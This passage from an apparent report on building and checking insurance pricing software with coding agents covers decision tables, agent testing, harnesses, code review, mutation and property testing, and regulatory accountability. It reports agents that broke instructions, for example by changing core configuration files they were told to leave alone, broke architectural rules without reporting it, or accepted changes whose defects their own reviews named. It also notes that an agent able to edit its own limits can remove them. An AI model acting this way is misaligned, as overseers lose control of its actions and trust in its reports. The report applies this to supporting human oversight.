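| Place | Who can read the rule | Who can change it | How to test it | Whether the insurer can reproduce an old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered code | Developers and agents | Developers and agents, by releasing new software | Run the whole engine through every sales channel | Only by running the old software with its old settings |
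| Rate table | Pricing staff can read the numbers, but not how the code uses them | Pricing staff, if the insurer gives them access | Compare the numbers with the approved rates, then check sample premiums | Yes, if the table keeps old rows and the calculation has not changed |
| Decision table with dates | Pricing staff, lawyers, developers and agents | Pricing staff, if the insurer gives them access | Check each row, and search for gaps and overlaps | Yes, if the insurer also kept the customer's details and the old calculation |
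| Model's instructions | Anyone | Anyone who may edit the text | Hold many conversations and check each one | Not reliably |

A decision table for the discount might look like this:

| Home policy active on the start date | Type of home policy | Car policy starts | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | House or flat | Until 31 August 2026 | 10% |
| Yes | House or flat | From 1 September 2026 | 12% |
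| Yes | Caravan | Any date | None |
| No | Any | Any date | None |

A simple program can search this table for customers who match no row. Here it would find those with a landlord's policy. Gaps like this in the business rules are easy to miss in code. If a customer whose car policy started in June complains in December, the engine can still find the 10% that applied.

With either kind of table, the code that reads it determines whether the discount comes before or after the price floor. The insurer should therefore define the sequence of steps once, use it in every sales channel, and keep old versions of it. Tables also let staff change prices without a software release, so the conformance tests need to run after every edit to a table or the code.

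Reproducing an old price is hardest when a language model applies the pricing rule. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) explains that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that its provider may update it without notice. The paper recommends fixing the model version, recording it with every output, and repeating the tests after any change. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that smaller models were more consistent and rated those with 7–8 billion parameters suitable for all regulated tasks. However, a model can be consistent and still calculate the wrong premium.

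The same variation does much less harm when an agent writes the code. In the actuarial paper, a model translated each of several programs ten times and produced different text each time, yet every translation passed the tests. An insurer can choose one of those versions, check it and keep it, but if a model calculates the premium itself, the variation affects what customers are charged.

### Testing rules that a model interprets

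Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *AgenTest* how much work it takes to test rules of this kind. They tested an existing benchmark's customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. These agents change bookings and issue refunds according to written instructions. In one case, Alice asked the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent added it and charged Bob's credit card, because its instructions didn't require it to check who owned the reservation.

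AgenTest works in four steps:

1. A model collects business rules from the agent's instructions, from the descriptions of its tools, and from general knowledge of the trade.
2. It splits each rule into separate situations. The airline allows a cancellation on any of four grounds, so the tests must cover each ground and also the cases where none applies.
3. AgenTest creates suitable customer records and a simulated customer, who talks to the agent. The customer may ask plainly, or use one of 67 strategies, such as missing a condition by a narrow margin.
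4. Fixed checks and a second model examine the messages, the agent's actions and the changes to the data.

This produced 551 specifications, and human reviewers judged 88% of them correct. AgenTest could build tests for 504 and ran three for each. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 specifications, and those on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121. When the simulated customer asked plainly, the DeepSeek agents broke only six, so testing them with just a few plain requests would have made them look far safer than they were. About 60% of the runs with a violation left no sign of it in the final data. For example, an agent might make a permitted change before the customer had agreed to it.

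The rule appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tools for 45 of the 89 broken specifications, and for 44 of the 121. In the remaining cases the agent had the rule but ignored or misapplied it, so better instructions alone would not be enough. Both models are small and fast, and the strategies were designed to provoke errors, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter an error.

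A conformance test for ordinary code takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result each time. AgenTest needed simulated conversations, a model to judge them, and people to review the results. The reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations it reported with DeepSeek. The insurer would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed models, because the two models broke different rules for different reasons. Quan and colleagues advise using the agent's tools to enforce rules about ownership, permitted values and the order of actions. For an insurer, the model would ask the customer questions and explain the price, while the pricing engine would calculate it.

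### How well agents choose a structure

Agents that write code also make architectural decisions, often without recording them. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The results ranged from 141 lines in two files to 827 lines in six files with a database. Some of the difference is unsurprising because the longer prompts asked for more features. But none of the prompts mentioned a database, and a developer who approved the feature might not notice that they had also approved a database.

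Agents may also omit structure that nobody asks for. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems by vibe coding, reports that the generated code usually lacked isolation rules and checks on users' roles unless the prompts specified them.

Written guidance helps, though its format matters less for strong models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on building the same small task-management system from descriptions in five formats, from plain prose to typed interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged between 8.33 and 8.50 out of 10 across the formats. For the four weaker models, the gap between the best and worst format was 0.83–2.42 points. Sonnet 4.6 judged all the results, including its own.

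One requirement in Canedo's test conflicted with the architecture because a notification needed information from a part of the system that the comment service was not allowed to call. Some agents met the requirement without breaking this rule, but others broke it and didn't report it. A pricing engine could easily contain a similar conflict, for example if a discount depends on home-insurance data that the engine may not query directly.

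Requiring agents to follow a prescribed structure can also make the software work less well. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service with more and more structural requirements, such as separate layers and a particular database. Among the more capable combinations of agent and model, the share of behaviour checks passed fell by 30 percentage points on average. Requiring layers alone lowered the pass rate by about 29 points for GPT-5.2 but did not lower it for MiniMax-M2.5. Newer models may do better, but an architect who adds a structural rule should still check both that the agent followed it and that the software continues to work.

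Structural damage was harder to find in real projects. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of them. Over about six months, adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8%, but the number of architectural "smells" (oversized components and tangled dependencies, such as two packages that each need the other) hardly changed, rising by a statistically insignificant 1.1%. Smells per line fell by 6.7%, but only because the code grew. The count doesn't measure whether somebody chose the right structure, and a discount rule repeated in three places might not affect it.

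### The harness as part of the architecture

An agent's harness determines which structural decisions the agent can make. In a discussion reported by van Heesch and colleagues, one participant said that people who vibe code skip architecture, so "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". An architect can protect the structure of a pricing engine through the harness's fixed checks, its limits on files and systems, and the context it gives the agent.

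Fixed checks are programs that always give the same result for the same code. For example, a check could reject any change that puts a discount percentage outside the decision table. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns a project's written instructions into such checks. Some examine the code, and others intercept the agent's commands. Instructions that need judgement still go to a language model, which can be wrong.

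Limits on an agent's access to files and systems work even when the agent ignores its instructions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that changed core configuration files after being told not to modify any existing code, and the system then failed to start. File permissions would have prevented this. An insurer could let agents edit the quote screens, let them read but not change the approved rates and conformance tests, and block their access to live customer records. A later section covers which changes also need a person's approval.

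The context supplied to an agent describes how the system is organised, but it may be wrong. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked agents' instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They estimate that only 2.2% of the references to files and folders were real errors. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were much less reliable. Of 184 such rules, the code already broke 33 when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The agent's instructions then contradict the code it reads. Running each rule as a fixed check when it is written would expose the conflict.

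Participants at the retreat that Thoughtworks reported on gave some figures for what a good harness achieves:

- One organisation said its harness had cut token use to a quarter or less.
- In a refactoring experiment, agents that received raw warnings from a linter, a program that flags suspect code, fixed under 50% of the problems. They fixed roughly 90% when the harness turned the warnings into step-by-step instructions.
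- One team combined linters with three models acting as judges, and the share of changes accepted at the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%.

These are practitioners' own reports, without sample sizes or methods. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the changes were better.

The two groups differed on who should write the harness. According to Thoughtworks, the best-performing teams let agents fail and propose improvements to the harness, which people then prune. One participant in the other discussion worked with a rules document that only people may edit. An insurer could combine these approaches by letting agents propose changes to the harness but not approve them, since an agent that can edit its own limits can remove them. Neither group had an established way to test a harness directly. Teams mostly judge it by the code the agents produce, which may be good only because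 the task was easy.

### Governed agents at a banking software firm

Zafin, a Canadian company, makes pricing software for banks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zafin uses its own product, AIOS, to control the agents that change this software. All six authors work at Zafin, which has a commercial interest in AIOS.

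In AIOS, a fixed control layer around the agents sets the order of the steps and the points where people review the work. Reviews can happen when a request arrives, after the agent has made a plan, and after it has finished. Each agent has its own identity in the staff directory and only the permissions its task needs. A proxy limits which outside systems it can reach. AIOS also records the agent's prompts, outputs and actions, and requires particular evidence, such as test results, before a step can end.

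Within a step, the agent chooses its approach and sometimes which model to use. If it finds an ambiguity, it can ask a question, and the work stops until somebody answers.

Zafin applied this to 49 real requests for new features:

| | Pricing platform | Deal-negotiation application |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 |
| Average estimated saving in effort | 38% | 76% |
| Average human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 |
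| Average work cycles per request | 6.7 | 9.4 |

A 38% saving means working 1.6 times as fast, and a 76% saving means working 4.2 times as fast. The 38% figure is more relevant to an insurer's pricing engine because it comes from a platform that also applies complex rules, whereas the 76% figure comes from an application that consists mostly of screens for bankers.

However, nobody did the same work without AIOS, so the developers estimated how much effort it had saved, and their team leaders checked the estimates. METR's first experiment showed how wrong such estimates can be. Daya and colleagues report that the controls stayed in place throughout, but not how many errors they caught. Zafin did not measure the quality of the code or compare AIOS with agents under looser control. The study shows that a firm can use agents on banking software with these controls in force, but not how much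 the controls contribute.

### Building or buying the engine

An insurer can also buy its pricing engine from a company like Zafin. Building one gives the insurer software that fits its own products and doesn't depend on one supplier. If agents make code much cheaper, building looks more attractive. Investors took this argument seriously enough that an index of American software companies fell about 25% in the first quarter of 2026 (Klotz, 2026, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*).

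Klotz thinks the argument holds for some software but not for most regulated systems. By a common rule of thumb, 60–80% of a system's lifetime cost comes after initial development. If development is 30% of the total and agents make it 80% cheaper, the firm saves only 24% overall, plus whatever agents save on later work. Established suppliers have also spent years gathering the certificates and records that regulators want, and they spread this cost over many customers. A firm that builds its own software must produce that evidence itself, and makers of coding agents disclaim responsibility for the code.

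| Type of software | Example | What Klotz recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Simple internal tools | A reporting dashboard | Build |
| Custom software that sets the firm apart | Features for customers | Consider building first |
| Standard software under heavy regulation | Financial reporting | Buy |
| Critical core systems | A bank's main account system | Buy, and build only around the edges |

A pricing engine fits two of these rows, because the formula sets an insurer apart from its competitors but the law regulates the result. Klotz suggests buying a core system and building selected modules, which would suit a pricing engine. The insurer could buy the rules engine, with its dated tables and audit records, and write the pricing rules itself.

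The reply is more convincing about evidence than about liability. A supplier can provide test records and may agree to pay for some failures, but the insurer is still responsible to its customers for the prices it charges. If a purchased engine applies discounts before the price floor by default, the insurer may owe the same remediation as if its own agents had written the code. It therefore needs its own conformance tests whether it buys or builds the engine, and before buying it should ask whether it can change the order of the steps and recalculate old premiums. Klotz's recommendations come from economic theory and have not been tested on real purchasing decisions. Suppliers can use agents too, so cheaper code may lower the cost of both buying and building.

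## Checking generated code: review, tests and their limits

An insurer must establish that its pricing engine calculates the right prices, whether it builds or buys the engine. Verification is any method of establishing that software meets its specification. The most familiar method is code review, but teams also review code for reasons other than finding errors.

### What code review is for

| Purpose | Example from the home-and-car discount | Whether an agent can serve it |
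|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | The reviewer notices that the code takes off 10% before it applies the price floor. | Often, but less reliably if the changed lines don't reveal the error |
| Spreading knowledge | A second developer learns where the discount is and why it works that way. | Partly: it can explain the code, but a colleague still has to learn it |
| Keeping a consistent design | The reviewer objects that the percentage belongs in the decision table. | Yes, if somebody has written the design rule down |
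| Giving independent approval | Somebody who did not make the change accepts it. | Partly: it can give a second opinion but can't answer for the result |

Human reviewers are not especially good at finding defects. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Deep logic errors often got through.

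To spread knowledge, Monperrus suggests that agents explain each change and update the documentation when it merges. That would help the developer who later extends the discount to pet insurance, but the explanation can include only reasons that somebody recorded. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

Design rules also depend on what people have written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) gives the example of a half-finished migration, where some parts of a system follow a new pattern and others the old one. An agent can point out the inconsistency, but somebody has to decide whether to finish the migration.

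Approval is independent only if the reviewer had no part in the change. According to research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The next section covers approvals that the law requires.

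### How much a team can review

Suppose ten engineers together make 20 changes a day, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. Review then takes ten hours a day, or one hour per engineer. That hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day, within the 10–15% that Monperrus gives for large organisations. If agents raise the number of changes to 60 a day, review takes 30 hours, or three hours per engineer. If the engineers still spend only an hour each, they have ten minutes per change.

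Authors spend time on review too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending a change for review and submitting it. With 60 changes a day, that would add six hours per person to the three hours of reviewing, for a total of nine hours, more than a working day. The real figure should be lower because agents can answer many of the comments themselves, but somebody still has to check their answers.

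A team can reduce this load by reviewing riskier changes more closely. If 45 of the 60 changes affect only the layout of the quote screens and pass automatic checks, the engineers could spend an hour on each of the other 15 and average an hour and a half per person.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied how practitioners think agents are changing review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used AI models to label a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from the results by hand. Much of the theory concerns how closely reviewers read. They propose that people skim when there is more code to review and are less suspicious when it looks polished. Reviewers can also struggle to judge whether code is correct when no human author can explain its purpose. They then learn less about the system from shallow reviews, which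 makes their next reviews worse. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues did not test these claims, and some of their sources come from companies that sell review tools.

Data from GitHub seem to conflict on whether human supervision of agents' code is weakening. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period. The findings may be compatible, because the first study measured whether anyone reviewed a change and the second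 measured how closely they looked.

Reviewing the code also doesn't cover everything an agent does. An agent may ask to run a command that deletes data or to read a file of customer records, and the finished code may show no sign of either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, which is not a significant difference. For six of the seven types of action, people who worked on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than others did. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

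In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The respondents were volunteers recruited online and may not represent developers in general, but an insurer still shouldn't assume that a careful code reviewer will also catch an agent opening live customer data.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, in July and August 2025. These developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks. To save time on review, they used four shortcuts:

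- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Such shortcuts may be reasonable for a prototype, but for a pricing engine, relying on passing tests is safe only if the tests are good, as several of the developers pointed out.

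### How many defects reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find. It used 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had found half of them before the change was merged, and the other half were found only afterwards. AI reviewers read each original change without being told that it contained a bug. A bug counted as caught if it was among the reviewer's first five findings.

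| Reviewer | Bugs found by people before merging | Bugs found by people after merging | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Original human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The table shows that AI and human reviewers each find bugs the other misses. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the human figures follow from how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs. The AI reviewer took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change. Progress was fast, since Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught only 47.7% of all the bugs. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

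On another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A reviewer needed other files, knowledge of the project or a test run to find the rest. A discount in the wrong place would often be such a bug, because the promise it breaks may be in an advertisement. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and colleagues found that humans were better at catching maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

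Giving people AI reviews may not automatically combine these strengths. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues, but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time.

An AI reviewer can also describe a defect in its comments and still accept the change. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), one configuration of the small model Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. The model may have treated the correct behaviour as something the specification didn't require. A team that relies only on the reviewer's verdict would miss those comments.

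AI reviewers seem particularly weak at noticing omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that 24.6% of human comments on agents' instruction files concerned something missing, compared with only 5.4% of AI comments. When three AI reviewers examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, the best of them raised 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict and the files were not program code, but they resemble specifications, so a pricing manager should not rely on an AI reviewer alone to find missing rules.

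Some commonly quoted figures count merged changes or resolved comments, not defects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that teams merged 45.2% of changes reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people, but the two groups of changes may have differed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that marking an AI comment as "resolved" doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem.

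### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring people to review most code. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents can serve every stated purpose of code review, at lower cost and on more code than people can.
2. Human review of agents' code gives little real assurance, because people approve code that looks right, and it can't keep up with the volume.
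3. The defects that only a human would catch are becoming rarer, while human review costs as much as ever.
4. An independent agent should therefore review the code, and people should step in only if it is uncertain or the risk passes a set threshold.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly strong, given how people say they supervise agents and how they approve more as they gain experience. But it shows only that human review is weak as teams now practise it. A team could also respond by giving people fewer changes to review and more time for each.

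The third premise fits the trend in the benchmark. Of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, Opus 4.6 missed 41% and Opus 5 missed 20%. A 20% miss rate is still too high for a pricing engine, though it may be acceptable for changes that are easy to reverse.

The first premise is the weakest. An agent can't learn the system on a colleague's behalf, and reviewers without the right context miss more bugs. Agent reviews of the same code can also vary, although Monperrus describes them as deterministic. In Zietsman's experiments, one AI reviewer found an error about the boundary of the "gas day", an energy industry convention, in only two of five attempts.

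Monperrus makes exceptions for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. People would also review changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". These exceptions probably cover most changes to an insurer's premium calculation, but fewer of those to its quote screens.

The exception for missing requirements is hard to apply. If nobody told the agent about a promise in an advertisement, the agent has no reason to flag the change as uncertain, and the insurer may not realize the promise is relevant either. It would be safer to send every change that can alter a price to someone who knows the pricing promises, whatever the reviewing agent reports.

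### When code and tests share a mistake

An agent may take "minimum premium $95" to mean that nobody may pay less than $95, and so write code that applies the minimum after the discount. If it then writes a test that expects a customer with a $100 premium to pay $95, the test passes even though the insurer promised a price of $90.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe this as a failure of independence, because the code and the tests come from the same interpretation of the specification. A second agent that reads the code and tests may adopt that interpretation too. They therefore recommend that a separate agent write tests from the specification before it sees the code. The agent that builds the software sees only the cases it failed, not the tests themselves, so it can't tailor the code to them.

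Their experiment supports the recommendation, but for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications, five times each. Its programs were correct every time, but its tests were incomplete. When Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, the builder's tests caught 85.1% on average. Another copy of the same model, working from the specification without seeing the program, wrote tests that caught 90.6%. After it also read the program and could add tests, its tests caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another provider, followed the same two steps and caught 85.1%, so using a separate copy of the same model helped more here than using another company's model. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so the difference may reflect how capable they are.

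Separate tests can also be wrong. After Sion and April corrected a fault in their own test program, the new tests would still have blocked a correct service in 8 of the 15 runs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open. A team needs somebody to settle disputes between tests and code instead of treating every failed test as a bug in the code.

An agent's own tests are weaker evidence of correct software on harder tasks. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When the last of an agent's own tests passed, its work passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the failed programs had passed the tests that the agent wrote for them. Neither result shows how many failures came from misread requirements and how many from incomplete tests.

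Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer can miss defects, and proposes having several independent agents review the code and requiring them to agree. Zietsman's experiments suggest where this would fail. Zietsman planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to review them without a specification. In one set of tests, Claude found all the textbook programming errors. It also caught the error every time when the code divided a yearly insurance premium by 365 even in leap years.

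Conventions from specialised trades were harder for the models to check. Four models from several companies each reviewed a function that broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and none found the error in five attempts. Claude also firmly described swapped fuel-reserve times for jet and piston aircraft as correct. Tests based on the written rules caught every bug, though Zietsman had designed them to target those bugs. The experiments were small and used models from early 2026, but an insurer's unpublished rules are even less likely than medical codes to be in a model's training data. If none of the agents has information about a rule, they can all approve code that breaks it.

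### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests. The changed program is called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, it survives, and the tests would probably miss a real error of that kind. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the usual measure:

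mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

Some mutants behave the same as the original code, so no test can kill them. For example, "if the premium is below $95, charge $95" gives the same results as "if the premium is $95 or below, charge $95".

The table shows the price after the 10% discount for three premiums, in a correct program with a $95 floor and in three mutants:

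| Program | Premium of $120 | Premium of $100 | Premium of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $108.00 | $90.00 | $85.50 |
| Takes off 20% instead of 10% | $96.00 | $80.00 | $76.00 |
| Applies the floor after the discount | $108.00 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| Has no floor | $108.00 | $90.00 | $72.00 |

A single test at $120 kills only the mutant with the wrong percentage, so the score is one in three. Adding a test at $100 kills the mutant with the wrong order. Killing the mutant without a floor requires a test at $80.

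*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) examined whether agents can write good tests from a specification alone. For each of 165 applications, it used an average of 74 mutants, which are copies of the program each altered to break one requirement. Tests written by Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the mutants, and those by GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. Yet when the same models built the applications from the specifications, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests. The agents often wrote too few tests and left out important combinations of inputs, such as a second file after the first. An insurer's discounts create many such combinations.

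These mutants were unusually hard to kill because most of them failed only one reference test. Agents did better on bug fixes in existing projects. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the agents' tests killed 68.1% of mutants of the code they had changed. The benchmark's hidden tests killed 77.1%, and the tests already in the affected files killed 45.6%.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. Suppose the insurer's program wrongly applies the floor last, and its tests expect $95 for a $100 premium. A mutant that applies the floor first charges the correct $90, so it fails the test and counts as killed, which raises the score even though the mutant was correct.

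### Testing a property of the discount

Most tests specify the expected result for one case. A property-based test states something that must hold in every case, and a program generates many inputs to look for exceptions. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used AI systems to write such tests for ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated earlier ones. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the others, so agents can write property-based tests that find real bugs.

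For the home-and-car discount, a useful property is that a customer with the discount must pay exactly 90% of what the same customer would pay without it:

price with discount = 0.9 × price without discount

The test generates a customer, asks the pricing engine for both prices, and compares them. If the engine wrongly applies a $95 floor after the discount, the results are:

| Premium before discount and floor | Price without discount | 90% of that price | Price with discount | Result |
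|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $95.00 | $85.50 | $95.00 | Fails |
| $100 | $100.00 | $90.00 | $95.00 | Fails |
| $120 | $120.00 | $108.00 | $108.00 | Passes |

The property fails at a premium of $100, exposing the error, but holds at $120, where the floor has no effect in either order. It fails at every premium below $105.56, so the generated customers need to include some with low premiums. If premiums were spread evenly between $50 and $1,000, one customer would reveal the error about 6% of the time, ten customers 45% of the time, and 100 customers 99.8% of the time. Deliberately adding customers with premiums near the floor would make the test even more reliable.

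The test doesn't need the pricing formula, the base rate, the rating factors or even the floor, because the engine supplies both prices. An agent therefore doesn't have to write a second version of the formula, where it might repeat a mistake from the first. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes the general method, metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs and is useful when nobody has a list of correct answers. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applies it to tax software by comparing similar taxpayers.

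The property would also have exposed the "cup" at Insurance Australia Limited, which hid the lost discount by inflating the premium listed on the certificate. In the earlier example, a customer with a 20% discount paid $900. The engine would have charged the same customer $1,000 without the discount, so the discounted price should have been $800. The test has to get the undiscounted price from the engine, not from the certificate.

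The engine rounds each price separately, so a correct pair can differ from the exact ratio by a cent. The test should either compare prices before rounding or allow a one-cent difference.

The property also determines the order in which discounts apply. If the insurer takes £20 off for buying online, the 10% discount must come off after the £20, as in the £342 premium in the earlier example. The pricing manager needs to confirm that the insurer intends this order.

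This test would miss many other errors. If the engine uses the wrong risk rating for a customer's area, both prices are wrong by the same proportion and the ratio is still 0.9. The property also holds if the engine has no floor, or if it gives the discount to customers with caravan cover. The insurer needs separate tests for these errors.

An agent that has misunderstood the floor may also write the wrong property, such as "no customer pays less than $95". The correct engine would then fail the test because it charges $90, and the engine with the wrong order would pass. Having an agent write both properties would at least expose the ambiguity, because no program can satisfy both for a customer whose premium before the discount is $100. The agent could then ask the pricing manager a precise question.

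### What a formal proof could add

A formal proof shows that a program satisfies a mathematical statement for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. With a premium of B before the discount and a floor of F, the correct engine charges max(B, F) without the discount and 0.9 × max(B, F) with it. The second is 90% of the first, so the property holds for every B and F. For the engine that wrongly applies the discount before the floor, an automatic solver could return a counterexample, such as B = $100 and F = $95.

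Formal verification would be most useful for the small part of the engine that calculates premiums. A proof could cover rare combinations of discounts that tests with random customers might miss. The proof would also have to describe the program's rounding, because a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee the price to the cent. Sion and April suggest formal verification for critical guarantees where the code allows it, and ordinary testing elsewhere.

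Sion and April also give a way to see what a proof leaves open. Let P be the program, S the specification, W the assumptions about the systems and data around it, and R what the people responsible actually need. The software is right if two conditions hold:

- P satisfies S.
- S and W together guarantee R.

A proof can establish that P satisfies S. If S says that the floor comes last, the proof will confirm that the engine applies it last, and the engine will overcharge people. If W includes the assumption that the home-insurance system always reports cancelled policies, the proof doesn't test that assumption. An agent could write the proof and a computer could check every step, but somebody who knows what the insurer promised would still have to read the statement being proved.

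## Who must answer for the code, and what regulators ask to see

Suppose a coding agent applies the home-and-car discount before the price floor, every test passes, and the insurer overcharges thousands of customers. Three kinds of duty are then easy to confuse:

- Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. The agent wrote the code, and a developer was responsible for instructing it.
- Accountability for a result is the duty to explain it and to bear the consequences if it is wrong. This usually falls on a named manager and, above them, the board.
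- Legal liability is what a court or regulator can enforce, such as a fine or remediation. It falls mainly on the insurer and occasionally on an individual.

A firm that delegates tasks to an agent remains accountable and liable for them. An insurer, for example, holds the licence and made the promise to the customer, while the agent has no legal personality, money or licence. The insurer could try to recover its costs from the agent's maker, but even a successful claim would not cancel its debt to customers.

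The same principle already applies to human suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT risk in finance and gives a firm's management body "the ultimate responsibility" for that risk. A firm may hire an outside company to check that it complies, but it remains fully responsible for the check. Under a later EU regulation on subcontracting, a supplier's use of subcontractors cannot reduce the management body's responsibility. Neither passage concerns coding agents, but if a firm can't pass this responsibility to a company it could sue, it is hard to see how it could pass it to a program.

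### Which rules mention AI-written code

Few official texts explicitly address AI-written code. One that does is BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), guidance from Germany's financial regulator on how DORA applies to AI. Under this guidance, the same rules apply whether a human or a machine writes the code. Readers have to infer how most other rules apply to AI-written code.

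| Rules | Whom they cover | Status in late 2026 | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and its technical standards | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU | Applied since January 2025 | By inference, except in BaFin's guidance |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | In force since 2002 | By inference |
| UK senior managers regime | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Covers insurers fully since December 2018 | By inference |
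| US model risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Replaced in April 2026 | Leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| UK model risk principles | Banks that use approved internal models | In effect since May 2024 | By inference |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Includes AI that prices life and health insurance | Postponed to December 2027 | Covers AI that sets prices, whoever wrote its code |
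| US state rules on insurance rates | Insurers | Differ by state | By inference |

BaFin identifies one hazard specific to generated code, which is that the code may call AI functions without the user's knowledge, for example by sending data to an outside model. This can turn ordinary software into an AI system. BaFin suggests analysing the code automatically to find such calls, and checking more deeply how good it is and whether people can understand it. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) also warns of hidden dependencies and vulnerabilities. Although that title refers to expectations, BaFin describes its guidance as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations.

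In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), the law scholar Ludvigsen argues that building security systems with language models conflicts with many EU security duties and makes basic traceability difficult. Part of the argument rests on studies of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, which are out of date. The traceability point is stronger, because nobody can fully reconstruct why a model wrote a particular line. However, DORA's rules on changes cover what the change was for, how the firm tested it and who approved it, and a firm can record all of this without explaining the model's reasoning.

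### Who may approve a change

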